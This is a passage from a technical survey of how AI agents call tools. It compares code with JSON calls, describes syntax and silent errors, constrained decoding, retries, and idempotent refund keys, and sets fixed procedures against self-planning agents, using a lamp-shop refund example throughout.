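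Patel and colleagues conclude that a model's generation, not its developer, determines how well it does with code. Their OpenAI results support this in part. The two oldest models failed badly with code, and the three newest gained the most from it. But GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the line-break fault, while GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did not. The Anthropic models show no trend in the main test. Code beat JSON by 3.9 points for Haiku 4.5, 6.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.6 for Sonnet 5, and the two tied for Opus 4.8. On the chains, the three newer Anthropic models did better with code and the two older ones with JSON, but two of the three GPT-5.6 models also did better with JSON.

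The effect of using code also differs among models of about the same age. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, code added 3 points for Grok-4.5, 5 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.8. Rai found an even wider range among the three models he tested, and for two of them the result depended heavily on whether the stubs described what each tool returns.

Training for the format seems to explain some of this. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on tasks involving financial data, code repositories, maps and web searches. With no special training or method, Qwen3-8B got 9.9% of the tasks right and Qwen3-32B got 15.7%. Writing code in the style of CodeAct, still without training, raised these figures to 20.9% and 25.5%. Du and colleagues then trained the models on recorded runs that showed when to combine several calls in one piece of code and when to stop and look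 at a result. With this training and HyperTool's own version of the format, the models reached 33.3% and 35.3%, so the smaller one did nearly as well as the larger. Code alone accounted for about half of the total gain.

The choice of format may also matter less for success as models improve. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which special tools for searching and editing files raised a coding agent's success by 10.7 points over a plain command line. In their own trial two years later, no set of tools changed the pass rate significantly.

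A trial that doesn't let models retry after an error can exaggerate the weakness of an older model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did about as well with code as with ordinary calls in the trial by Felendler and colleagues, but each did about 20 points or more worse with code in the trial by Patel and colleagues. Felendler's system returned the error message to the model and let it write a new program, whereas Patel's stopped after one script. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the retry may not fully explain the difference. But a model that usually gets its program right on the second attempt would be usable in most products, and Patel's trial would count each of those tasks as a failure.

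## Syntax errors and other failures of generated code

Whether a second attempt helps depends on how the first one failed. A program that stops before its first line has done no harm, but one that stops after paying a refund may pay it again when it reruns. These are the lines of the lamp shop's refund program that matter here:

```python
order = get_order(order_id="A-1042")
check = check_eligibility(order_id="A-1042")
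if check["eligible"]:
    issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=order["amount"])
    send_email(to=order["email"], template="refund_sent")
```

A model could get them wrong in at least five ways:

| Failure | Example | When it appears | What can catch it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | No colon after `if check["eligible"]` | Before any line runs | A parser |
| Unknown name or wrong type | `issue_refunds(...)`, which does not exist | When Python reaches the line | A type checker |
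| Wrong assumption about a tool's output | `check["is_eligible"]` | When Python reaches the line | A type checker if the stub declares the fields, otherwise a test |
| Other runtime exception | The payment service does not answer in time | During the run | A test that simulates the outage |
| Silent error | `if check:` | Never | A test with an ineligible order |

The silent error occurs because `check_eligibility` returns a dictionary such as `{"eligible": False, "reason": "too late"}`, and Python treats any non-empty dictionary as true. The program would therefore pay every customer, eligible or not, and report success each time.

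The shop's stub also limits what a type checker can do. It declares the return type only as a dictionary and lists the fields in a line of ordinary text, which the checker ignores, so the checker would accept `check["is_eligible"]` whether or not that field exists.

Some mistakes pass every check in the table. If one of two lamps arrived broken and the program refunds the whole order, the code is valid, the types match, and a test on single-lamp orders succeeds. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the refund with the customer's message. Testing is also harder for a code policy than for a fixed program, because a program the model writes for one customer usually runs for the first time on that customer's real order.

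### How common each failure is

Recent models rarely make syntax errors in Python. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, gave 15 AI systems 133 research-level problems and a mathematics package called SageMath, which the systems used by writing Python-like code. Their programs raised 2,547 exceptions:

| Exception | Number | Share |
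|---|---|---|
| Type error | 786 | 31% |
| Name error | 664 | 26% |
| Attribute error (a field or function that an object lacks) | 426 | 17% |
| Syntax error | 336 | 13% |
| Other | 335 | 13% |

Grok 4.3 made 248 of the 336 syntax errors. It kept joining statements with semicolons and then adding a `for` loop on the same line, which Python does not allow. For the other 14 systems, syntax errors made up 4% of exceptions. Claude Opus 4.7 made two syntax errors in 435 calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 made none.

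The name errors mostly occurred because some models reused variables from an earlier piece of code, even though each piece ran in a fresh interpreter. DeepSeek 3.2 had 151 name errors, while Opus 4.7 had none. These counts cover only code that stopped with an exception, so they exclude silent errors.

Other languages show a similar pattern. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. Only 6% of the errors that kept programs from compiling were syntax errors, and 94% were type errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that missing imports were the most common compilation errors in C++, making up 56.6% of the total. A parser would accept most programs with such errors.

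In office work, programs often fail because the data is not structured the way the code requires. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested agents on investment banking tasks, in which they wrote Python scripts to handle spreadsheets. Missing dictionary keys and wrong types caused nearly half of the command-line failures. The agents recovered from most tool errors within the same run.

### The line-break fault

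One syntax error nevertheless had a large effect on the comparison of code and JSON by Patel and colleagues. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote a backslash and the letter n where a script needed a line break. Inside a piece of text, these two characters, `\n`, stand for a line break. Between two statements, Python rejects them. But the damage varied greatly from test to test:

| Model | Main test, JSON → code | Chains, JSON → code | Large batches, JSON → code |
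|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% → 55.0% | 92.3% → 86.5% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% → 62.1% | 98.1% → 40.4% | 96.9% → 90.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% → 55.0% | 76.9% → 80.8% | 100% → 100% |

Patel and colleagues attribute the fault to a gap in the models' abilities. They argue that the prompt can't be the cause, because GPT-5-nano, a smaller and older model, wrote correct scripts with the same prompt. But this shows only that the prompt doesn't confuse every model. The other three might still succeed in a different setup, and the table suggests that two of them would. On chains, which normally need scripts of several lines, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better with code than with JSON, and GPT-4o scored only six points lower with code.

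The setup of the main test was awkward. The model could not pass its script straight to Python. It had to write a command for the computer's command line, `python3 -c '...'`, with the script between the quotation marks, and put the whole command into a JSON argument. JSON does not allow a real line break inside a text field, so the model has to write `\n` there, and the software converts it. Compare these two requests:

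```json
{"command": "python3 -c 'import json\nprint(1)'"}
{"command": "python3 -c 'import json\\nprint(1)'"}
```

The first version works. In the second, the doubled backslash stands for a literal backslash, so Python receives the characters `\n` instead of a line break and fails. The prompt told the models to use real line breaks instead of `\n`. That instruction is correct for Python but not for the JSON around it, and a model that confuses the two layers could easily produce the second version.

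In the examples that Patel and colleagues print for chains and batches, the model passes its script directly to a tool called `execute_python`, without a command line. If all the runs in those tests worked this way, the command line probably contributed to the failures of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini in the main test. It can't fully explain GPT-4.1's failures, because that model fell by 58 points on the chains. On the 31 requests in the crowded-context test, GPT-5.4-mini got 45.2% right with code when it saw only the relevant functions, but 80.6% when it saw 128 functions. This also suggests that the setup contributed to the failures, since irrelevant functions can't have taught the model how to write a line break.

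Earlier evidence suggested that wrapping code in JSON causes mistakes. Aider's *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024) describes a test in which models returned code either as plain text or inside a JSON field, where they had trouble with quotation marks and special characters. According to Willison (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate was 60.5% with plain text and 54.1% with JSON, and DeepSeek-Coder V2's was 60.6% and 51.1%. But the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did about equally well in both formats (60.0% and 59.6%), so JSON alone may not explain why a later version failed in the 2026 trial. Rerunning the main test with scripts passed as plain text would settle the question.

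For a developer, a syntax error is more of a nuisance than a danger, because the parser stops the script before it calls any tool. The software can then return the error message or accept code in another format.

### Wrong assumptions about what a tool returns

Mistakes about a tool's output are harder to prevent because the model writes the program before any results are available. Describing return values in the stubs helps. When Rai removed these descriptions, success fell sharply for Gemma and Nemotron, and the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Even after he allowed for similarities between tasks from the same template, the plausible range for the drop was 12 to 36 points for Gemma and 19 to 57 for Nemotron.

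The descriptions made the stubs longer but reduced total token use by about 1,600 to 6,100 per task. A likely reason is that the agents had fewer failed programs to repair.

Rai's first stubs had no such descriptions, which made Nemotron look much worse at code than at JSON. He warns that earlier comparisons may have measured the quality of the stubs instead of the models' skill with either format. He suggests that software could learn the form of a tool's results from past calls and check each program against it before the program runs, but he has not tested this.

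In the refund program, a wrong field name may not cause an exception. Careful programmers often write `check.get("eligible")`, which returns `None` instead of raising an exception if the field is missing. If the model wrote `check.get("is_eligible")`, Python would treat `None` as false, and the full program would send every customer a refusal without reporting an error.

Unchecked assumptions about things other than return values also cause failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents to identify the decisive error in each. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was an unverified false assumption about the task or environment.

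### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent most syntax errors by controlling which tokens the model may write. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of them. With *constrained decoding*, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%:

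*p*′(token) = *p*(token) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens)

Suppose the lamp shop wants the model to write one action and an amount in whole dollars. A small grammar describes the valid texts:

```
call:   action "(" amount ")"
action: "refund" | "charge"
amount: digit | digit amount
digit:  "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

The vertical bar means "or", and the rule for `amount` allows any number of digits. If the customer should get $39 back, the steps might look like this:

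| Text so far | Model's preferred token | Allowed tokens | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `pay` | `refund`, `charge` | `refund` |
| `refund` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| `refund(` | `$` | any digit | `3` |
| `refund(3` | `9` | any digit, `)` | `9` |
| `refund(39` | `)` | any digit, `)` | `)` |
| `refund(39)` | a polite sentence | end of text | end of text |

The model can't write `pay` or `$`, even if it gives them a high probability. But blocking tokens also raises the probability of every token that remains. Suppose the model gave `pay` a probability of 60%, `refund` 30%, `charge` 2% and everything else 8%. If the software blocks everything except `refund` and `charge`, the probability of `refund` rises to 30/32, or about 94%, and that of `charge` to 2/32, or about 6%. The chance of charging a customer who wants her money back has roughly tripled, although the model was most likely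 to write `pay` before the blocking.

Researchers first applied constrained decoding to tool calls when syntax errors were still common. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolDec, which turns a tool's documentation into a set of states, each listing the tokens the model may write next. The model must write the name of an existing tool and then its arguments, but it can skip optional ones. On a benchmark with more than 10,000 online tools, Mistral-7B without ToolDec made errors in over 90% of tasks and solved none. GPT-4 made errors in 2% to 5%. These figures include invented tool names and wrong argument names as well as broken grammar. ToolDec reduced the error rate to zero for every model the team used it with.

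Programming languages are harder to constrain than tool calls because they have many more rules and a model's tokens do not line up with the units of the grammar. One token may contain half a function name, or a bracket and part of the next word. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a precomputed table of which tokens fit each position in the grammar. In the paper's example, a model has to write a formula for the area of a triangle in a tiny language with four functions, including `math_sqrt` for square roots. Without constraints, LLaMA-7B invented a function called `math_area`. SynCode blocked `_area` after `math`, and the model continued with `_sqrt`.

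SynCode removed all syntax errors in JSON and 96% of those in Python and Go. The remaining errors came from programs that reached the length limit before they were complete, which made them invalid even though SynCode had allowed every token in them.

Mündler and colleagues extended the method from grammar to types. In one of their examples, a model has to finish this TypeScript function, which checks whether a text is a whole number:

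```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects a string, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which follows the grammar but doesn't compile. The team's system tracks the type of every variable. It searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()`, and blocks continuations that can't lead to the right type. This cut compilation errors by more than half, but the number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% when models wrote new code or translated it from another language. The system covers a large part of TypeScript but not Python, the language in which most agents write their programs.

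All of these methods need access to the model's token probabilities. A developer who rents a closed model can use these methods only if the provider offers them.

### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

The lamp shop's grammar accepts `refund(39)`, `refund(39000)` and `charge(39)` equally because it defines only which texts are valid, and the right action depends on what happened to the lamp. Similarly, for the area of a triangle with sides of 2.27, the grammar accepts both the correct formula, `math_sqrt(3) / 4 * 2.27 * 2.27`, which gives 2.23, and `math_sqrt(2.27)`, which gives 1.51.

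Zhang and colleagues, who developed ToolDec, caution that a call without syntax errors can still be a mistake. With ToolDec, Mistral-7B made no syntax errors but still completed only 26% to 51% of the tasks, depending on the test and the search method. On 68 arithmetic problems, ToolDec reduced an early LLaMA model's syntax errors from 27.9% of tasks to none, but accuracy rose only from 6% to 13.2%.

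Newer tests of structured calls also find that most errors are in the content of the calls rather than their syntax. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025), none of the models wrote malformed JSON, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters. Among the models that the researchers had trained to use tools, the most common error was wrong arguments. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) likewise found that most models consistently made errors in values and types.

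Format errors still occur in longer tasks. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tested agents on everyday jobs with calendars, notes and email. Of the runs that failed, 75% contained a format error, such as invalid JSON, a missing field or a wrong file name. In 95.4% of the failed runs, a change to one of the real tools was missing, incomplete or misdirected. The agents often produced plausible intermediate results without making the change the user wanted.

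Checking the result can catch some silent errors. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, had 24 agents build financial models of companies in spreadsheets, using a Python interpreter and a tool for writing files. One workbook passed 96% of the criteria, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. A few lines of code can detect this, because assets must equal liabilities plus equity. No such rule can show whether a growth forecast is sensible. All 24 agents did better on the mechanical parts than on those that need judgement, with a median gap of 26 points out of 100, while senior analysts had a gap of 3.6 points.

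### What retries can fix

Retries are very effective against random failures. If 6% of programs crash and attempts fail independently, the chance that the first attempt and two retries all fail is 0.06³, or about 0.02%.

The final failure rate is much higher if some of the failures are systematic. Suppose 1% of jobs always fail, for instance because the stub gives the wrong field name, and random crashes bring the total to the same 6%. The other 99% of jobs then crash about 5% of the time. Two retries eliminate almost all the random crashes but leave the 1%, so the final failure rate is about 1.01%. That is nearly 50 times the rate under independence, although both systems have the same failure rate on the first attempt. Neither calculation includes silent errors, which produce no error message to trigger a retry.

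Real agents are much closer to the second case. The main example in *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software repairs on its first attempt. It solved 81.2% within three attempts, but would have solved 98.6% if the attempts were independent. Yang argues that a failed attempt stays in the context and makes the next one worse, so he recommends clearing the context before a retry. His model matches the result almost exactly, but this is no evidence for his explanation, because he calculated the success rate of later attempts from that same result. Some repairs may instead have been too hard for the agent on every attempt. Yang reports another agent that started afresh for each attempt and solved 33.2% of tasks with one attempt and 49.5% with five, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. He attributes this gap to tasks that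 stay hard.

Deleting a failed call from the context can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. After the models had seen a call fail, its probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%. Most of this effect came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it, and an instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Agents normally use far larger models, which may behave differently, but this remedy is easy to try.

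Snopov and Magai found that after a piece of code failed, the next one ran successfully 69% to 77% of the time for five of the current models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 16% of the time for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 made few programming errors. Many of its failures were calculations that exceeded the 45-second limit, and it kept trying variants of the same impossible calculation.

Recovery also depends on the error message. *LH-Bench* (2026) recorded 590 errors by three coding agents that turned design files into software. The agents recovered from more than 85% of the syntax, type and build errors, for which a compiler gives a precise message, but from only 17% of the errors with ambiguous signals about a configuration. Developers can also handle some errors without involving the model. When a service has received too many requests, the software for *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025)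 waits and tries again. It returns an error to the model only if the model caused it, for example with a wrong argument. The model also reads fewer error messages this way, which is useful because an attacker can hide instructions in them.

### Paying a refund twice

A retry can do damage if the failed program had already changed something. Suppose the model gets the name of the email field wrong:

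```python
if check["eligible"]:
    issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=order["amount"])
    send_email(to=order["email_address"], template="refund_sent")
```

The program refunds a customer $38.50 for a lamp and then stops with `KeyError: 'email_address'`. The model corrects the key and runs the whole program again, so the customer receives a second refund, for a total of $77. A syntax error could not have caused this, because Python would have rejected the program before the first payment.

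Structured tool calls make this mistake less likely. The refund call would have returned its own success result, so the model would only have to repeat the email. A code policy can get the same benefit if it runs in small pieces and keeps its variables between them, as in CodeAct, because the model then needs to rerun only the last line.

Neither format helps if the reply gets lost. The payment service may pay the customer just before the connection drops, and the program then receives only a timeout. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the agents in one group were told in writing that an action may have taken effect despite a timeout, and that they should check before repeating it and ask a person if they could not find out. But a check can mislead. One of the test's tools published posts on social networks, and on Weibo a new post could take three minutes to appear in the list. An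 agent that checked after one minute would find nothing and might publish the post again.

The safest solution is to make the tool *idempotent*, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The caller attaches a key that identifies the payment, and the tool remembers which keys it has already handled:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, claim_id):
    if claim_id in paid:
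        return paid[claim_id]      # already paid: return the old receipt
    paid[claim_id] = pay(order_id, amount)
    return paid[claim_id]
```

If the corrected program runs again with the same claim number, the customer gets her email but no second payment. The shop could still pay twice if two requests arrive at the same moment, or if its server crashes after paying but before saving the receipt. To prevent this, the shop has to pass the claim number on to the payment service, which must record the number and the payment in a single step.

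An order number would be a poor key, because the shop would refuse a legitimate second refund if the other lamp broke a week later. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period in which it happens. This works without a claim number, but a retry gets a new key if it falls into the next period or if the model has corrected the amount. The customer could then receive two payments. A number from the shop's contact form would stay the same in both cases.

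Some services ignore such keys. The social media tool in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* honoured them on Mastodon but not on the other networks. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* uses a separate component to check whether the first attempt succeeded before allowing another. This prevents most duplicates, but two attempts made at nearly the same time can still both go through.

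Even with a service that supports keys, a model may use the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one, and tested which they used to retry after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. The lamp shop can avoid this problem with any model by having its own software add the claim number to each refund request, so the model never has to choose a key.

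## Trials of fixed procedures against agents that choose their own steps

In the trials that compared code with JSON, the model chose the steps in both versions. Other researchers have compared agents that plan their own work with systems that follow an order of steps people fixed in advance. Only one of the trials below compares a handwritten program with an agent that writes code, and its results are hard to interpret.

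### The same procedure in two forms

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written sequence of steps that staff must follow for a task. A developer can put an SOP into a model's prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or have software release it one step at a time. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters compared the two in 15,475 trials with four freely downloadable models. The procedures came from SOP-Bench, a set of business tasks with simulated tools and known answers. They covered 13 areas of work, such as classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and checking business customers.

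Both versions used the same procedure text. In one, the model could read the whole procedure from the start. In the other, the model called a tool named `run_sop` and received only the first step. It had to carry out each step and report what it had done before receiving the next. The server fixed the order of the steps, but the model still made the tool calls and applied any "if" conditions in the text.

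Schabert and Peters wanted to know whether a model had followed the procedure as well as whether its answer was right. If *N* is the set of tools they expected for a task and *C* is the set of tools the model called, a run counts as *adherent* when

|*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*| ≥ 0.5,

that is, when the model called at least half of the expected tools. *Grounded success* is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct. This is a loose standard. In the refund example, a model that called only `get_order` and `issue_refund` would have used two of the four expected tools and would count as adherent, although it never checked eligibility. The measure also ignores the order of the calls and their arguments.

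The table gives each result with the whole procedure in the prompt, followed by the result with separate steps. It leaves out one of the 13 areas, where the procedure branches too widely for the measure:

| Model | Adherence | All correct answers | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 65.5% → 67.8% | 61.0% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 81.7% → 79.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
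| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 86.9% → 82.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 87.8% → 84.0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |

Adherence rose for every model, but the three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy, more than chance would explain. Ministral, by far the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded success. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance, so about two thirds of the gain came from answers that were already right but were now reached with the required tool calls.

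Correct answers from non-adherent runs fell from 2.1–4.5% of all runs to 0.2–0.3%. Most of the striking cases involved checking business customers, with 90 tasks per model. When Kimi had the whole procedure in its prompt, it gave 71 correct answers, but in 34 of those runs it had called fewer than half of the expected tools. With separate steps it gave 54 correct answers, all grounded. A bank that has to prove it made its checks would probably prefer the 54 grounded answers. DeepSeek's results are less encouraging, because its correct answers fell from 73 to 35 and its grounded ones fell from 37 to 35.

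The improvement in adherence also depends on the threshold. If a run must include every expected tool, adherence falls from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi when the steps arrive separately. Schabert and Peters caution against relying on this measure, because SOP-Bench does not list the tools that each task needs. They had to reconstruct the lists, and lists based on correct runs from one version made the other version look worse. For the two strongest models, it remains unclear whether separate steps make a complete run more likely. A lamp shop would care about this because the one missing call could be the eligibility check.

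Delivering the procedure one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as putting it in the prompt, because the model had to run at every step and reread the growing conversation with no discount for repeated text. For Kimi, the cost per task rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. Fixed procedures aren't always more expensive than agents. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared engineered workflows with an agent that had the same tools and found that the agent had the higher computing cost.

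How people wrote the procedure mattered more than how the model received it. In a preliminary study, DeepSeek gave 60.8% correct answers with the original SOPs and 82.6% with rewritten versions, which named the exact tool for each step, stated thresholds, covered unusual cases and marked requirements with words such as "MUST". Accuracy fell to 78.0% when the model received the rewritten procedure in steps. The team had corrected some procedures using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks it later used for the final test, which may have favoured the step-by-step version.

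### Procedures that branch

The effect varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the four models, separate steps raised grounded success by 39.8 points in detecting spoofed traffic, where Ministral and DeepSeek had scored below 10% with the prompt. Separate steps lowered grounded success by 21.6 points in classifying videos and by 14.0 points in one of two tasks on referral abuse. The tasks with large losses had procedures that branch like a decision tree, and a model that sees only the current step can't look ahead to later branches.

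In a pilot run on customer service, the procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before the conditions for resolving it, so the model escalated cases before considering whether they were resolved. An agent that read the step records swapped the two within a minute, and the gap between the step-by-step version and the prompt shrank from 14 points to 4.

These losses are not strong evidence against scripts, because the server never evaluated a branch itself. The lamp shop's script runs `if check["eligible"]` as code, whereas `run_sop` would send the model a sentence about eligibility and let it decide. *STAGE* (2026) is closer to a script, since it runs a procedure as a graph of steps under deterministic control. It did better than a baseline with the same model in all 18 comparisons. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by 7.5 to 16 percentage points on referral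 abuse, by 10 to 45 points on retail and by 30 to 60 points on telecom support, which required the most routing between steps. It also cost more than the baseline in most of the comparisons, partly because of extra turns and retries.

A fixed procedure also repeats its tools' mistakes. Schabert and Peters excluded a 14th area, warehouse inspection, after finding that its simulated barcode checker contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. With separate steps, DeepSeek called the checker, used its result and got 45% of the tasks right. With the whole procedure in the prompt, it ignored the tool, read the barcode result from the input data and got 57% right. The step records exposed the broken tool, which the higher score would have hidden.

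Some jobs require almost no decisions from a model. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared conventional automation, in which software repeats scripted actions, with an autonomous agent in a healthcare setting. Both were equally reliable at completing the steps in an online portal, but the scripted system classified 98.9% of exams correctly and the agent 96.5%. The agent's accuracy also changed by 3.5 points between two rounds with the same patients, and this remains unexplained.

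### Travel plans with the rules built in

Qiu and colleagues claim a much larger advantage for their Source Code Agent, in which a human-written program controls the steps and calls a model only at set points. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that has a system search a closed database of flights, hotels and restaurants and write an itinerary. A plan passes only if it meets both the user's stated requirements, such as a budget, and unstated "commonsense" rules, such as returning to the city of departure.

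The strongest competing system was ATLAS (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work among several model-run agents. One searches for options, another works out which rules apply, a third writes a plan and a fourth checks it. Qiu and colleagues report that, with Claude Sonnet 4 in both systems, 35.56% of the Source Code Agent's plans passed, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS.

The two figures may come from different sets of tasks. TravelPlanner has a test set of 1,000 requests and a validation set of 180. Qiu and colleagues write that they averaged three runs on the test set, but no number of passes in 3,000 attempts gives 35.56%, while 64 out of 180 does. The rates at which their plans met all the commonsense rules (54.44%) and all the stated requirements (38.89%) also match whole numbers of passes out of 180. Choi and colleagues report 23.33% for ATLAS with the same model on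 the validation set. If the Source Code Agent's result comes from that set, its lead is about 12 points instead of 18.

The systems were also given different information. According to Qiu and colleagues, the blueprint encodes eight commonsense rules and five kinds of stated requirement, the same 13 constraints that the benchmark's official scorer enforces, though they write elsewhere that explicit checks for the stated requirements have yet to be added. ATLAS had to infer the rules from the user's request and its search results. Two rules are hard to guess because real travellers often break them. A plan may not include the same restaurant twice or combine flights with driving one's own car.

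When Choi and colleagues told ATLAS about these two rules, its score on the validation set rose from 23.33% to 33.33%, or 60 of 180 requests, only four fewer than the Source Code Agent's 64. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS scored 44.44% on the validation set without the rules and 59.44% with them, while Qiu and colleagues report 40.00% for their own system with that model. Much of the apparent advantage of a fixed procedure could therefore come from knowing the scorer's requirements.

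Choi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to give a planner all the rules beforehand. They mention an earlier system that did so, which combined GPT-4 with a mathematical constraint solver and passed 93.9% of the time. Their objection makes sense for a travel assistant that gets new requirements from every user. It is weaker for the lamp shop, which wrote its own refund rules and doesn't want an agent to infer them. Such a business benefits from being able to build expert knowledge into a script, even if doing so makes the benchmark a poor test of fixed control flow.

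The paper's other headline result, 11 rule violations compared with 275 for ATLAS, is not reliable. It covers only the commonsense rules, and the Source Code Agent broke more of the users' stated requirements than ATLAS did. The count of 11 is also far too low to match the paper's own pass rates. If 54.44% of plans met every commonsense rule, the rest each broke at least one, which means at least 82 violations if there were 180 plans, or about 456 if there were 1,000.

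### A handwritten program against a code-writing agent

To address the objection about expert knowledge, Qiu and colleagues wrote out the blueprint's 13 constraints as text and added them to the prompts of three rival systems. They then compared all four systems on 100 travel requests, again with Claude Sonnet 4. Because one rival, CodeAct, writes code, the comparison directly tests a handwritten procedure against a code policy. The Source Code Agent scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and CodeAct 19.0. ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between written reasoning and single actions, scored 17.0.

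It is unclear what these scores measure. Qiu and colleagues define them as the average share of constraints that a plan satisfies, giving equal weight to commonsense rules and stated requirements. In their main experiment, the Source Code Agent satisfied 92.71% of the commonsense rules and 49.76% of the stated requirements, which would give a score of about 71. The reported 37.2 is much closer to its rate of fully successful plans. They also tested for statistical significance with McNemar's test, which is meant for yes-or-no outcomes. If the scores are pass rates, the handwritten program produced almost twice as many successful plans as CodeAct. If they are shares of constraints, the two experiments must differ greatly in some other way. The ranking may be right in both cases, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

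The trial also changed two things at once. The blueprint had a fixed order of steps and enforced rules in code. CodeAct chose its own steps and had the rules only as text. Yet a developer could give CodeAct the same enforcement through a tool, for example one that accepts an itinerary only after these lines have run:

```python
used = set()
for meal in plan.meals:
    if meal.restaurant_id in used:
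        raise ValueError("Restaurant used twice")
    used.add(meal.restaurant_id)
```

The model could then write any program, but it could not submit a plan with a repeated restaurant. A trial that applied the same checks to the fixed procedure and the agent would show how much the fixed order contributes. There seems to be no such trial, and no direct comparison with current models on business procedures such as refunds. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and results on newer models suggest that generated code has since become more reliable and that models have become better at following long prompts.

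Qiu and colleagues also compared the Source Code Agent with ReAct, which had no blueprint to follow, in two further tests. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the Source Code Agent completed 130 of 134 tasks and ReAct completed 122, or 128 when it could reflect on its failures and try up to three times. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science, the Source Code Agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (56.7%) and ReAct completed 13. Qiu and colleagues also report a much higher average of 70.4% over three runs of ScienceWorld, so the four-task lead isn't a reliable measure of the difference between the systems. Both systems failed at tasks such as growing plants and working out patterns of inheritance, where a procedure written beforehand can't anticipate what the agent will discover. Qiu and colleagues accept that a blueprint helps more when people can define the work well.

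### Sorting goods for customs

Customs classification ought to suit a fixed procedure, since the tariff itself prescribes the order of the steps. The six-stage workflow by Zhang and colleagues matched the benchmark's six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 products, but the team did not run a self-planning agent for comparison. The closest available figures come from *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark:

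| System | Model | Six-digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% |
| SmolAgents, with product images | GPT-5 | 62.4% |
| SmolAgents, without images | GPT-5 | 59.8% |
| No tools, with images | GPT-5 | 60.0% |

The workflow's lead over the best agent is less than two points, and the two use different models, so these results do not favour either design. The agent did only slightly better than GPT-5 without tools. Its advantage was much larger for the full ten-digit codes (46.8% compared with 29.3%), whose last four digits vary by country. The workflow's results cover only six digits.

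Adding expert rules to a prompt did not reliably improve accuracy here either. Yang, Lan and colleagues gave agents six decision rules that customs experts use, such as preferring a specific heading to a general one. Accuracy on ten-digit codes fell from 46.8% to 43.8% for SmolAgents, rose from 41.3% to 43.0% for a second agent and stayed the same for a third. The fixed workflow instead retrieves the legal notes for the headings still under consideration and has the model rerank the headings using those notes.

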